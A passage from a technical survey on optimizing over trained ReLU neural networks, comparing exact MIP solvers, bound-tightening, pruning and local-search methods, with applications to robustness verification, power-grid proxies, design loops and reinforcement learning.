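Dividing the work differently helped more than allowing extra time. Liao and colleagues first ran α,β-CROWN briefly, then used many small MIPs to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. Each MIP had binary variables only for the few ReLUs that seemed to matter most, and used the linear relaxation for the rest. To choose those ReLUs, they solved one linear program and used its solution to estimate how much encoding each ReLU exactly would tighten the bound. This reduced the undecided share on the six hard networks from 20–58% to 8–15%, with average times of 46 to about 420 seconds per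 image. Much of the difficulty therefore came from how the solvers used their time.

### Training networks that are easier to solve

If the user can choose how to train the network, the most direct approach is to make its neurons stable. Xiao and colleagues add a penalty of −tanh(1 + lu) for each neuron, where l and u are the bounds on its input. The product lu is negative for an unstable neuron and at least zero for a stable one, so lowering the penalty pushes neurons towards stability. Xiao and colleagues reported considerable speedups in verifying networks trained this way.

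Tsay tested the same penalty on networks that approximate functions and found little benefit. All three sets of five-layer networks still took over 1,800 seconds at the penalty's lowest strength. Tsay suggests that the penalty's gradient is too weak. This can happen when a neuron's bounds are wide. With bounds of −1 and 1, the argument of tanh is 0, where the slope is 1. With bounds of −5 and 5, the argument is −24 and the slope is about 10⁻²⁰, so the penalty has almost no effect on training. Bounds are often narrow in a small box around an image and much wider over a function's whole domain, which may explain why the penalty worked better for Xiao and colleagues.

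Tsay proposes three alternatives:

- **Bound width:** the average of u − l over all neurons.
- **Stability:** the smaller of −l and u for each unstable neuron, which is how far it is from becoming stable.
- **Relaxation gap:** the difference between the network's output and the linear relaxation's value at training points.

The next table compares them on five-layer networks, with each penalty at its lowest weight, 10⁻⁴. Test error and training time are relative to ordinary training and averaged over the three functions.

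| Penalty | Test error | Training time | Solve time, Peaks | Solve time, Ackley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | over 1,800 s | over 1,800 s |
| L1 regularization | 33 | 1.7 | 91 s | 1,304 s |
| Xiao and colleagues' penalty | 1.01 | 2.2 | over 1,800 s | over 1,800 s |
| Stability | 0.80 | 3.0 | 4.1 s | 492 s |
| Bound width | 0.78 | 2.5 | 2.1 s | 470 s |
| Relaxation gap | 0.90 | 10.9 | 70 s | 592 s |
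| Bound width and relaxation gap | 0.89 | 10.3 | 0.6 s | 2.5 s |

Combining the last two penalties made the networks at least 700 times faster to solve and slightly more accurate on average. Tsay doesn't claim that accuracy improves in general, and stronger penalties reduced it. At ten times the strength, the combined penalty cut solve times to 0.2 seconds or less, but the test error was 3.75 times that of ordinary training. At a hundred times the strength, the test error was 43 times that of ordinary training.

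The small network shows why accuracy can suffer. Its last neuron, ReLU(x − 2), has bounds of −2 and 1. Changing the bias from −2 to −3 would make the neuron inactive on the whole interval and remove a binary variable. But it would also remove the peak at x = 3, lowering the maximum from 3 to 2. The solver would quickly find a maximum that is wrong for the original function.

Training time also matters if the user has only one query. Ordinary training of a five-layer network took about 108 seconds. The bound-width penalty added roughly two and a half minutes, and the combined penalty added about 17 minutes. Including training, the bound-width penalty alone takes less time for a single Ackley query, but the combined penalty takes less for two or more.

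Training for robustness is harder, in theory. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding weights that make a ReLU classifier robust on even one input is among the hardest problems in a class that researchers believe is strictly harder than NP. This is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out training methods that usually work.

### Solving a pruned copy

These penalties don't help when the network is already fixed. For that case, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, prune a copy of the network by setting its smallest weights to zero. A MIP solver then optimizes over the pruned copy, and they run each input it finds through the original network to get the true output.

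They tested this on 160 searches for adversarial examples, using classifiers with two or four layers of 32 or 64 neurons and a limit of 300 seconds. With 90% of the weights removed, the pruned copy led to an adversarial example faster in 92.5% of the searches. The pruned copies were barely more accurate than random guessing, but this did little harm because they checked every candidate on the original network. Retraining the copies raised the figure to 96.3%, but when the retraining time was included, solving the original directly was generally faster.

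The results for output optimization were more modest. Pham and colleagues used 180 untrained networks with random weights and gave both approaches ten minutes. With 95% of the weights removed, the pruned copy led to a higher output on 82% of the five-layer networks but on only 24% of the two-layer ones. Pruning helped mainly on the networks that were hardest for the exact solver. These percentages may not carry over to trained networks.

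A pruned copy can supply an incumbent for the original network but not an upper bound. Removing the smallest output weight from the small network leaves −4·ReLU(x−1) + 5·ReLU(x−2). A solver can easily prove that this function's maximum on the interval is 0, but the original network's maximum is 3.

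## Local search on networks too large to solve exactly

When a network is too large for an exact solver, local search is the practical alternative. It moves from one input to a better one and keeps the best output it finds. Like PGD, it gives an incumbent but no upper bound. Several recent methods improve on plain PGD by using the network's linear regions.

### Walking from region to region

Fixing every neuron in its state at the current input defines a linear region, and one linear program (LP) finds the best input in that region. This input is usually at a corner, where some neurons receive exactly zero and several regions meet. The search must then choose which of these regions to explore next.

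*Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022) checks all the neighbouring regions at once by solving a small mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Only neurons whose pre-activation is zero at the current point have free binary variables. The search repeats this step from each better point it finds. When no neighbouring region contains a better point, the search has reached a local maximum and restarts from a random input. A later paper named this method MILP Walk.

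The small MIP can grow with the number of inputs. A corner in n₀ dimensions has at least n₀ tight constraints, each either an input at its limit or a neuron at zero. With 10 inputs, there are typically at most 10 free neurons and 1,024 neighbouring regions, but with 1,000 inputs there can be hundreds of free neurons.

Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks: Taking a Relaxing Walk*, check only one neighbouring region. Their method, LP Walk, continues past the corner in the same direction by 1% of the distance it has just moved, then solves an LP for the region it lands in. It stops when that region contains no better point. From the same point, MILP Walk's next move is always at least as good, but LP Walk's moves take less computation. The 1% step is a compromise, since a longer step can skip a small region and a much shorter one can be lost to rounding error.

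On the small network, LP Walk from x = 1.5 finds x = 1, steps to 0.995, finds x = 1 again and stops with an output of 2. MILP Walk stops there too, because x = 1 is the best point in both regions that touch it. Both methods need a new starting point to escape a local maximum.

LP Walk takes its starting points from the relaxation of the whole network. It first searches from the relaxation's solution. Then it picks a neuron at random, favoring those whose relaxed binary variable is far from their actual state. It forces that neuron into the opposite state, solves the relaxation again and searches from the new solution. For the small network, the relaxation's solution is x = 1, where the last neuron is off. Forcing that neuron on moves the solution to x = 3, the global maximum.

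### Comparisons with MIP solvers

Perakis and Tsiourvas compared MILP Walk with four MIP formulations on networks with random weights, giving each method an hour. They also tested plain sampling, which solves one LP per random input and never moves to a neighbouring region. These are the best outputs for networks with two layers of 100 neurons.

| Inputs | Plain sampling | MILP Walk | Best MIP formulation |
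|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 100 | 1.463 | 1.846 | 1.769 |
| 500 | 3.858 | 5.034 | 4.771 |
| 1,000 | 6.179 | 7.495 | 6.086 |

With 1,000 inputs, even plain sampling beat every MIP formulation. On one-layer networks, MILP Walk matched or beat the best formulation at every size, but the differences were small.

Some MIP runs on the two-layer networks ended without any solution, even though any allowed input provides one. When Perakis and Tsiourvas started each solver from the best result of 1,000 plain samples, every run produced a solution, and the basic formulation's results improved by about 4% on average. With 500 inputs, however, three of the four formulations ended with exactly the same value, which suggests that they never improved on their starting input.

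Tong, Cai and Serra then compared LP Walk with Gurobi and MILP Walk, again with random weights and a one-hour limit. They used five networks for each of 18 sizes, with up to 1,000 inputs and three layers of 500 neurons. LP Walk's result was at least 1% better than Gurobi's in 55.1% of cases and at least 1% worse in 12.4%. Against MILP Walk, the figures were 64.4% and 12.2%. Gurobi did well on one-layer networks but found no solution on some of the wide, deep ones, so giving it a starting input would probably have narrowed the gap.

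The number of local searches each method completed in the hour helps explain LP Walk's lead over MILP Walk:

| Layers × width | Inputs | LP Walk | MILP Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 10 | 2,882 | 2,562 |
| 2 × 100 | 100 | 331 | 40 |
| 3 × 500 | 100 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 × 500 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |

Another test used a trained network, a digit classifier with two layers of 500 neurons. For each of 50 images, the total change across all pixels was limited to 5. LP Walk did at least 1% better than Gurobi on 68% of the images and at least 1% worse on 30%. On 10% of the images, LP Walk found an adversarial example and Gurobi did not. Gurobi did better on a larger share of cases here than on the random networks, but testing one classifier isn't enough to tell whether training was the reason.

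### Perturbed gradient steps

Three local searches in an hour is very few, and the largest network in that comparison had only 1,500 neurons. Tong, Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the LP with a gradient step, which costs far less. Their method, Perturbed Projected Gradient Ascent (PPGA), works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the input region X.
2. Move to P(x + γ∇f(x)), where γ is the learning rate and P projects back onto X.
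3. Keep the best point found overall and the best since the last restart.
4. Count the improvements that are smaller than a fraction ε of the current output. A larger improvement that sets a new overall record resets the count to zero.
5. When the count reaches k, restart from the best point overall plus random noise.

The noise in each input has standard deviation Ξ/√n₀, so the whole jump is typically about Ξ long, regardless of the number of inputs.

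On the small network, a search that has settled at x = 1 must jump more than 1 to the right to reach the better basin. With Ξ = 2, 31% of restarts jump that far, compared with about three in ten million with Ξ = 0.2.

Restarting near the best point found so far can work much better than restarting at random. On the network that adds up 20 copies of the small one, a random start almost never leads to the maximum of 60. With PPGA and Ξ = 2, each input has about a 1.3% chance per restart of jumping from one basin to the other. The search keeps a new point only if it raises the output, so it reaches 60 after about 300 restarts on average. This example suits PPGA especially well because the inputs don't interact. PPGA would need far more restarts if several inputs had to jump together to raise the output.

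### Step sizes from the distance to the next region

The learning rate is hard to choose for a deep network because the gradient can be tiny. A second version, PPGA-LR, calculates the distance to the next region. It computes each neuron's input g at x and the change Δg when x moves by the whole gradient. An input that is moving towards zero would reach it after a fraction −g/Δg of that move. The smallest such fraction, u, gives a distance of u‖∇f(x)‖ to the next region, where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the gradient's length. This distance is exact if all the neurons are in the first layer, but otherwise it is an estimate.

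In the small network at x = 1.5, the gradient is −2. The first neuron's input is 1.5 and the second's is 0.5, so their fractions are 0.75 and 0.25. The third neuron's input is moving away from zero, so it doesn't count. The smaller fraction gives u = 0.25, so the next region starts 0.5 away, at x = 1.

An ordinary step has length γ‖∇f(x)‖. With the settings that Tong, Zhu and colleagues chose, PPGA-LR in effect takes a step of that length or of length u, whichever is larger. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the next region is 0.02 away, so u = 0.2. With γ = 0.1, an ordinary step would be 0.01 long and stay inside the region. PPGA-LR takes a step of 0.2 instead, which crosses about ten regions if they are similar in size. The rule never shortens a step, so it doesn't help if the learning rate is too high.

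### Scoring searches against each other

Tong, Zhu and colleagues compared PPGA, PPGA-LR, LP Walk and plain projected gradient ascent on 36 network sizes. The networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, 2, 4, 6 or 8 hidden layers, and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 neurons per layer. The largest had 80,000 ReLUs and about 710 million weights. They ran each method for two hours on each of 20 random networks of each size.

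No exact solver could supply the true maxima, so they used performance profiles. For each network, a profile divides the best output that any method found by the output of the method in question. It then plots the share of networks on which this ratio is at most some factor τ. At τ = 1, it shows how often the method did best. Here is an invented example with two searches and three networks:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 1.25 |
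|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 67% |
| Search B | 9 | 8 | 10 | 33% | 100% |

Search A finds the higher output more often, but search B's result is always close. The profile would be the same if the true maximum were 20 on every network and both searches reached at most half of it. The ratios also depend on where zero falls on the output scale. Adding 100 to every output would bring them all below 1.05 without changing the searches.

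LP Walk did best on the three combinations with the smallest depth and width, and the gradient methods did better on larger networks. LP Walk improved relative to the gradient methods between 30 minutes and two hours, so with a longer limit it might have been the best method on somewhat larger networks too. PPGA-LR was worse than PPGA with two hidden layers but was the best method with six or eight. PPGA's advantage over plain gradient ascent shrank at a width of 10,000, probably because each step takes so long that the plain method has little time to get stuck.

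The two-hour limit excludes tuning time. For each gradient method and network size, Tong, Zhu and colleagues tried 45 combinations of settings for five minutes each on five extra networks, which adds up to almost 19 hours. A user with a single large network would also have to do some tuning or accept worse settings.

The tuning may also partly explain PPGA-LR's advantage over PPGA on deep networks, because it tried no learning rate above 5, which may be too low for PPGA. In a separate case study on one network with six layers of 1,000 neurons, PPGA converged poorly at rates of 5 and 50, while PPGA-LR did well at low rates.

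A bigger limitation is that all 720 networks had random weights. Tong, Zhu and colleagues argue that random functions make the results more representative than a few trained ones would, and the choice allows comparison with earlier work. But with their random weights, the gradient shrinks as layers are added, which is the problem PPGA-LR is designed to solve. Training usually counteracts this shrinkage, because a network that barely responds to its inputs is not very useful. Gradient steps should also take little computation on trained networks, but the methods may rank differently.

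### Problems with further constraints

Projection is easy for a box, but many applications also have whole-number decisions or limits on the network's output. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, split such problems in two. They give the whole-number variables x a continuous copy u and minimize

cᵀx + dᵀf(u) + λᵀ(u − x) + (ρ/2)‖u − x‖².

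The algorithm keeps two copies of the same variables, x and u. In each round, a MIP solver first optimizes x with u fixed, on a subproblem that doesn't include the network. A gradient method then optimizes u with x fixed. After each round, the algorithm adds ρ(u − x) to the multipliers λ, which pushes the copies together, and it stops when they agree.

Agreement does not mean that the answer is optimal. Suppose we maximize the small network's output over whole numbers, starting from u = 1.2 with λ = 0 and ρ = 10. The MIP solver picks the nearest whole number, x = 1. The u that maximizes f(u) − 5(u − 1)² is then also 1, so the method stops with an output of 2, although x = 3 gives 3. Zeng and colleagues prove convergence to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but they assume that the network's part of the objective is convex and smooth, and ReLU networks are generally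 neither.

The main test of dual decomposition was to adjust samples of unsafe water, within a budget, so that a network would classify as many as possible as drinkable. For a network with six layers of 128 neurons and 500 samples, dual decomposition took 8.7 seconds, while a big-M encoding in SCIP took at least 900 seconds. Its solutions matched SCIP's in quality at every size compared. SCIP ran with default settings and without the stronger formulations, so the speedup over the best exact method is probably smaller.

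Dual decomposition took less than 90 seconds even with 64 layers of 512 neurons, where SCIP could not provide a comparison. Oddly, only 40% of runs on the smallest network (two layers of 16 neurons) converged within 50 rounds, while all runs converged on networks with at least 16 layers of 128. This may be because very deep networks can have tiny gradients, in which case u hardly moves away from x and the copies agree almost automatically.

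Liu and Dvorkin (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks: Difference-of-Convex Algorithm and Application to Data Center Scheduling*, relax the ReLUs instead. They write a neuron with input s and output y as y = s + v, where y ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and yv = 0. They then drop the last condition and add a penalty ρyv to the objective. For s = −0.5, the correct values are y = 0 and v = 0.5, with no penalty. Setting y = 1 requires v = 1.5 and gives a penalty of 1.5ρ.

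The penalty is not convex, but it is a difference of two convex functions:

yv = ¼(y + v)² − ¼(y − v)².

The algorithm replaces the second square with its tangent at the current point, which leaves an easy convex problem. It solves this problem, moves to the solution and repeats. If ρ is too small, the result violates the ReLU constraints. If ρ is much too large, the algorithm converges slowly and can end at a poor solution. To choose ρ, Liu and Dvorkin solve an LP in the region around a random input. They use its solution to calculate the smallest penalty that could work, and found that 1.2 to 2 times this value was enough.

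They used neural networks to predict what data centers pay for electricity, then searched for the cheapest way to distribute demand. On a network with two layers of 50 neurons, the algorithm matched Gurobi's optimum of $194,400 with negligible error. A network with five layers and 1,000 neurons could not be solved exactly, so they compared the results with randomly chosen allocations. The algorithm converged properly in 47 of 50 cases, in about an hour on average. It cut costs significantly in about half of those 47, and there was little to save in the rest because the grid had little congestion. Random allocations are a weak baseline, and projected gradient steps would have been a natural comparison because the constraints were linear.

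Another option is to simplify the network and keep the exact solver. Plate and colleagues remove neurons that are almost always off, merge neurons that switch on and off together, and adjust the remaining weights to compensate. On a chemical plant design problem with three embedded networks and additional binary choices, this cut solving time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference.

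### Estimating the gap without the optimum

Bound propagation can give an upper bound even for a large network, but the bound may be too loose to show whether a search came close to the maximum. Without a useful bound, the only evidence of how well a search did comes from the searches themselves.

Repeating a search can prove that an earlier run missed the global optimum. Perakis and Tsiourvas ran MILP Walk twice on the same networks. On the two-layer network with 750 inputs, the first run reached 5.384 and the second 5.414, so the first run's optimality gap was at least 0.03, or about 0.6%.

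After N independent restarts, the probability that the next one sets a new record is at most 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to be the best. This bound doesn't limit how large the improvement could be. After 100,000 PGD runs on the 20-copy network, the next run has at most a one in 100,001 chance of beating the record, but the gap is most likely still 4. The bound doesn't apply to PPGA, because its restarts depend on earlier results.

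Perakis and Tsiourvas go further and estimate how many samples are enough. They show that the best of N samples is within ε of the maximum with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε^(−1/γ).

Here γ is a negative number that describes how quickly good values become rare near the maximum. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, about 300 samples are enough if γ is −0.5, but 30 billion are needed if it is −0.1. The user therefore has to know γ quite accurately.

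They estimate γ by fitting a standard probability distribution to the sampled values. The theorem assumes that these values follow a smooth distribution near the maximum, but a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so its regional maxima can take only finitely many values. On the small network, for example, a sample gives 2 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3. A smooth curve may fit well when there are many regions, but the fit depends almost entirely on common values. A narrow peak that no sample has landed on has no effect on the estimate of γ.

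## When an approximate answer is enough

An approximate answer is enough when more computation could not change the decision that depends on it. On the small network, gradient search from the centre of the interval finds an output of 2, and the linear relaxation proves that no output exceeds 3.67. These bounds are enough to decide whether the output can exceed a given limit if that limit is below 2 or above 3.67.

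| Can the output exceed | Answer from 2 and 3.67 | Answer after one split |
|---|---|---|
| 1? | Yes, x = 1 gives 2 | |
| 2.5? | Open | Yes, x = 3 gives 3 |
| 3.2? | Open | No, the bound is 3 |
| 4? | No, the bound is 3.67 | |

If the question is only whether the maximum exceeds a threshold, the search can stop once the incumbent is above the threshold or the upper bound is at or below it. Only thresholds inside the certified gap need more work. If the answer is probably yes, the search needs a better incumbent, and if it is probably no, it needs a tighter upper bound. Restarting gradient search above x = 2 would settle a threshold of 2.5, but not one of 3.2, because restarts can't tighten the upper bound.

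The rule also covers decisions with more than two options. Suppose an engineer will accept a network whose output stays below 1.5, add a limiter to one whose maximum is between 1.5 and 4, and reject one that can exceed 4. The maximum here is between 2 and 3.67, so the engineer should add the limiter whatever the exact value is.

### Refuting and proving a safety claim

An approximate answer can be enough to check whether a network's output stays below a safety limit. The check is settled by finding either an input that pushes the output above the limit or an upper bound on the output that is below it. The exact maximum matters more when an engineer has to decide how much safety margin to build around the network. An upper bound is still safe to use, but a loose one makes the margin larger than necessary.

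Both exact and approximate answers are needed for neural networks that help run electricity grids. Grid operators repeatedly solve optimal power flow problems to determine how much each power plant should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost within the grid's limits. A network trained to predict the solution, known as an optimization proxy, can be much faster than a solver, but it may perform poorly on an untested pattern of demand.

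Suppose a grid has two plants, a cheap one that produces up to 60 MW at $20 per MWh and another that charges $50 per MWh. A proxy that always assigns 60% of the demand to the cheap plant is optimal at 100 MW. If all the test cases have demands between 95 and 100 MW, the proxy's cost is at most about 3% too high. At 60 MW, however, it assigns only 36 MW to the cheap plant, and the cost is $1,920 per hour instead of $1,200, which is 60% too high.

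Real proxies can have the same problem. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) notes that a proxy's average excess cost can be under 1% while its worst case is orders of magnitude larger. It cites three earlier studies that found worst-case performance was often far worse than average.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) introduced a mixed-integer programming method for computing the exact worst case over the whole input region, for a version of the problem called DC optimal power flow. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) sought guarantees on the largest violation of the grid's constraints, the largest distance between the predicted and optimal decisions, and the largest excess cost. They also used the known physics of the grid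 in training, which reduced the worst-case violations compared with conventional networks.

Finding the largest excess cost looks harder than an ordinary output optimization query because the lowest possible cost is itself the answer to an optimization problem. Write x for the demand, C for the cost, f(x) for the proxy's schedule and y for any schedule that meets the demand within the grid's limits. The worst excess cost is the maximum over x of

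C(f(x)) − min C(y).

The worst case equals the maximum of C(f(x)) − C(y) over x and y together, because subtracting a minimum is the same as adding the maximum of the negative. A solver can therefore choose the demand x and the better schedule y in a single maximization. Any allowed pair of x and y gives a valid lower bound on the worst case, so gradient search can provide incumbents.

*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) combines the two approaches on large power flow problems and on knapsack problems, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A projected gradient attack finds inputs on which the proxy performs badly, and an exact formulation provides the guarantee. If an operator tolerates an excess cost of up to 5%, the attack alone may be enough to reject a proxy, because a single case above that limit, such as the 60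 MW case in the two-plant example, rules it out.

### Why one gradient step can find a violation

A calculation on random networks helps explain why simple attacks often succeed. Take a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k neurons and no biases:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁ᵀx) + … + aₖ·ReLU(wₖᵀx).

Each output weight aᵢ is 1/√k or −1/√k at random, and each entry of wᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The sign of f(x) is the network's classification. If the entries of x have a typical size of 1, the length of x is about √d and each ReLU's input follows a standard normal distribution.

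The output f(x) then has variance 1/2, so it is typically about 0.71 away from zero. The gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. About half of the neurons are active, each term has a squared length of about 1/k, and the terms point in nearly unrelated directions. The gradient's length is therefore also about 0.71.

A step of length s along the gradient changes the output by about 0.71·s, so a step of length 2 is enough to change the output's sign for about 95% of inputs. When an input x has 784 coordinates, its length is 28, so this step is 7% of that length. With a million coordinates, it would be 0.2%.

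The calculation assumes that the gradient barely changes during the step. With 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons, a step of length 2 changes each ReLU's input by about 0.1, so only a few percent of the neurons switch on or off. The network is therefore close to linear over that distance, so a gradient step works well.

This rough calculation concerns only whether the output can cross zero. The maximum over the same region could be much higher than the value one step reaches. Trained weights are also not random, and adversarial training is designed to make such steps fail. Even PGD, which takes many steps, missed some attackable images in Tjeng and colleagues' tests.

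### Judging a defence

A failed attack does not prove robustness, so a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, especially if the defence masks its gradients. Marro and Lombardi list several defences that later attacks broke, including defensive distillation and various detectors for adversarial examples.

Comparing two defences can require proofs as well as attacks. Suppose attacks leave network A with a robust accuracy of 60% and network B with 50%. Both figures are upper bounds, so B could still be more robust. If a verifier then proves that A is robust and correct on 52% of the images, A is more robust, and we don't need either network's exact robust accuracy to choose between them.

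Marro and Lombardi also propose running an attack on every input the classifier receives. Their method, Counter-Attack, flags the input if the attack finds a differently classified input within a distance ε. A slower but more robust model, or a person, can then handle the flagged input. If the attack is exact, Counter-Attack catches every alteration of size ε or less that changes an image's classification, because the original image is within ε of the altered one and is classified differently.

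Exact attacks are often too slow to use for detection, so Marro and Lombardi suggest using faster attacks and correcting the distances they find with a line fitted to exact distances. A cautious user can lower the line to miss fewer attacks, but this causes more false alarms.

A low line, meant to have 1% of the exact distances below it, stayed close to that percentage on new images. A high line, meant to have 99% below it, was less reliable and had only 90% below it on one adversarially trained digit classifier. Even a line that achieves its intended percentage gives no guarantee for a single input. On the small network with x₀ = 2, an attack that moves left finds a distance of 0.75, while the smallest is 0.5. Correcting for an average excess of 4% lowers the attack's distance to 0.72. If ε is 0.6, the input then appears safe, although a change of 0.5 is enough to produce a bad output.

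An attacker makes this worse by choosing which image to submit. If the line is too high for 1% of ordinary images, the attacker can look for one of those. Marro and Lombardi also caution that their results may not hold for other kinds of images or other defended models. A corrected distance is therefore better for estimating how robust a network is on average than for certifying a single decision.

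### Choosing a design when the network is only a model

When a network stands in for a real process, an exact maximum of the network may not be the best setting for the process. Suppose the network's prediction is within e of the real result everywhere in the region, and a search returns an input with an optimality gap of g. The real result at that input is then at most

g + 2e

below the best possible. One e is there because the network may overrate the chosen input, and the other because it may underrate the best one. If e is 1 and g is 0.1, closing the gap improves this guarantee only from 2.1 to 2.0, so the time would be better spent on improving the model.

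The formula gives the worst case. Errors matter only if they change the ranking of good candidates. If a network overestimates the output by exactly 5 for every input, its best input is also the best one for the real process.

An exact optimizer can do worse than a local one by finding an input whose output the network overestimates. Suppose the small network models a real process correctly up to x = 2, but from there on the real output rises with a slope of 1.5 instead of 3. The exact optimizer returns x = 3, where the network predicts 3 but the process gives 1.5. Gradient search from the centre returns x = 1, where the network correctly predicts 2. The local search does better here by luck, because it cannot reach the part of the interval where the network is wrong.

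More thorough searches also tend to produce more inflated predictions. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good and the network's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 3.2 too high. If a search considers only 10 of the designs, its highest prediction will be about 1.5 too high. The exhaustive search therefore overestimates more without finding a better design.

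Inflated predictions do less harm if the user tests each chosen design and adds the result to the training data. *Constrained Discrete Black-Box Optimization using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Papalexopoulos et al., 2021) studies this kind of loop. Each step trains a new network on all the results so far, finds the untested design with the highest prediction, and tests it. Each network starts from different random weights, so predictions vary a little from one network to the next, which helps the loop explore.

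One study compared an exact MIP solver with an evolutionary search that could evaluate the network up to 10,000 times per step. Each run tested the real objective 1,000 times. The exact solver led to an equal or better final result on 22 of the 30 unconstrained problems. Chance would not readily explain this result, although the 22 include any ties. The exact solver was also slightly faster, averaging 7.9 seconds per step compared with 9.0 for the evolutionary search.

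The exact solver's advantage grew with the size of the problem. In a second test, each design consisted of 100, 200 or 400 yes-or-no choices, with limits on how many choices in certain groups could be "yes". The two solvers led to similar results with 100 choices, but the exact one did considerably better with 400. At that size, it took 17 seconds per step, compared with 57 for the evolutionary search.

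Exact solving was feasible because the networks had only 16 hidden neurons, which allow at most 65,536 on/off patterns. Larger networks brought no significant benefit in the constrained test, probably because the loop had too little data to train them well. The DNA problems had only 65,536 possible designs (sequences of eight letters from an alphabet of four), so evaluating the network on every design would also have found its exact maximum.

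Papalexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that finding the network's exact maximum does not guarantee the best real design. They ran the loop on 61 benchmark problems with known good solutions, 20 times each. It matched the best known solution at least once on 20 problems and came within 10% on another 25.

The choice of model also mattered. On the DNA problems, a mix of linear and tree-based models did well with evolutionary search alone. On a problem about designing image classifiers, a linear model with an exact solver led at first, but the neural network later overtook it. Exact optimization seems worth using when it takes only seconds, but it can't make up for a poor model.

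### Choosing actions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. One approach trains a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward Q(x, a) of taking action a in state x. Finding the best action in a given state is an output optimization query in which x is fixed and a varies. Training involves the same query, because the target for each action is

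r + γ·max Q(x′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. Training therefore requires a huge number of these maximizations.

*CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways to find the action that maximizes a Q-network's output: a MIP solver, gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method, which samples actions, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. The Q-networks had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 ReLUs, and the agents controlled a pendulum and five simulated robots. The table shows each method's average return (higher is better) with its best settings, for the widest range of actions in this comparison.

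| Task | Numbers per action | MIP | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy | Median MIP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | −143 | −146 | −145 | not given |
| Hopper | 3 | 460 | 428 | 417 | 84 ms |
| Walker2D | 6 | 289 | 296 | 305 | 105 ms |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 719 | 736 | 687 | 263 ms |
| Ant | 8 | 413 | 443 | 451 | 88 ms |
| Humanoid | 17 | 460 | 623 | 530 | 71 ms |

Gradient ascent took about 0.1 milliseconds per query, so the MIP solver was roughly 500 to 2,800 times slower. Ryu and colleagues compared the MIP solver, gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method in 14 settings, including some with narrower action ranges. The MIP solver led to the highest return in all six Pendulum and Hopper settings and in one HalfCheetah setting. Gradient ascent or the cross-entropy method did best in the other seven.

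Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The Hopper returns in the table, for instance, have standard deviations of around 150. The MIP solver's advantage on Hopper still seems real, because it was larger when Ryu and colleagues averaged over all 32 combinations of training settings. The average return was 352 with the MIP solver and 252 with gradient ascent.

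Ryu and colleagues suspect that the exact solver did badly on Ant and Humanoid because the small Q-network could not model these tasks accurately. If a Q-network overrates some actions, a more thorough search is more likely to pick one of them. That action's inflated value then enters the training target for the previous state, so the error can spread. Ryu and colleagues reduced this risk by using one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it.

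This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. A better test would be to use the exact solver with a larger Q-network on Humanoid and see whether the solver's disadvantage disappears. The larger networks in the paper were trained only with gradient ascent.

They also tested whether early training needs accurate maxima, since a rough maximum may guide the Q-network just as well as an exact one while the network is still poor. They gave the MIP solver a loose tolerance at first and tightened it as training went on. This cut the median solving time by 29% to 80% in five settings, and the average return rose in four of them.

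Gradient ascent showed a similar pattern. On Humanoid with its full action range, a single step per query was too crude, but running all 200 steps was unnecessary. A single step led to a return of 500, and 200 steps led to 690. Stopping at a tolerance that tightened over time took 89 steps on average and led to a return of 716.

When Ryu and colleagues replaced every maximum with a fast upper bound from a relaxation, returns fell on all six tasks, including from 703 to 333 on Humanoid. The bound was more useful for identifying maximizations the program could skip. If the training loss ignores some examples, the bound can show that an example will have no effect, so its maximum doesn't need to be computed.

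### Planning with a learned model

A robot can also plan by predicting the results of a sequence of actions. A network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the planner feeds each prediction back in to predict the following state. If each action consists of 2 numbers and the plan has 20 steps, the planner chooses 40 numbers. If the network has 1,000 ReLUs, the planner in effect optimizes over a network with 20,000 ReLUs, because it uses the same network 20 times.

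*BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses branch and bound for this problem but does not try to prove that a plan is optimal. It searches each part of the range of possible actions for a good plan and uses a modified version of CROWN to discard parts that look unable to beat the best plan so far. It splits some of the remaining parts because they already contain good plans, and samples others to keep exploring.

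Shen and colleagues report that their planner beat existing sampling-based methods at pushing objects around obstacles, sorting objects and routing rope, both in simulation and on real robots. It also handled networks that are too large for MIP-based planners. A loose bound wastes some search time, and a wrong one could make the planner miss a better plan. Neither problem makes the returned plan worse than the network predicts. For long plans, prediction error is a larger concern than the bounds, because it accumulates from step to step. Lowering the predicted cost by another 1% may achieve little if the prediction is off by 10%.

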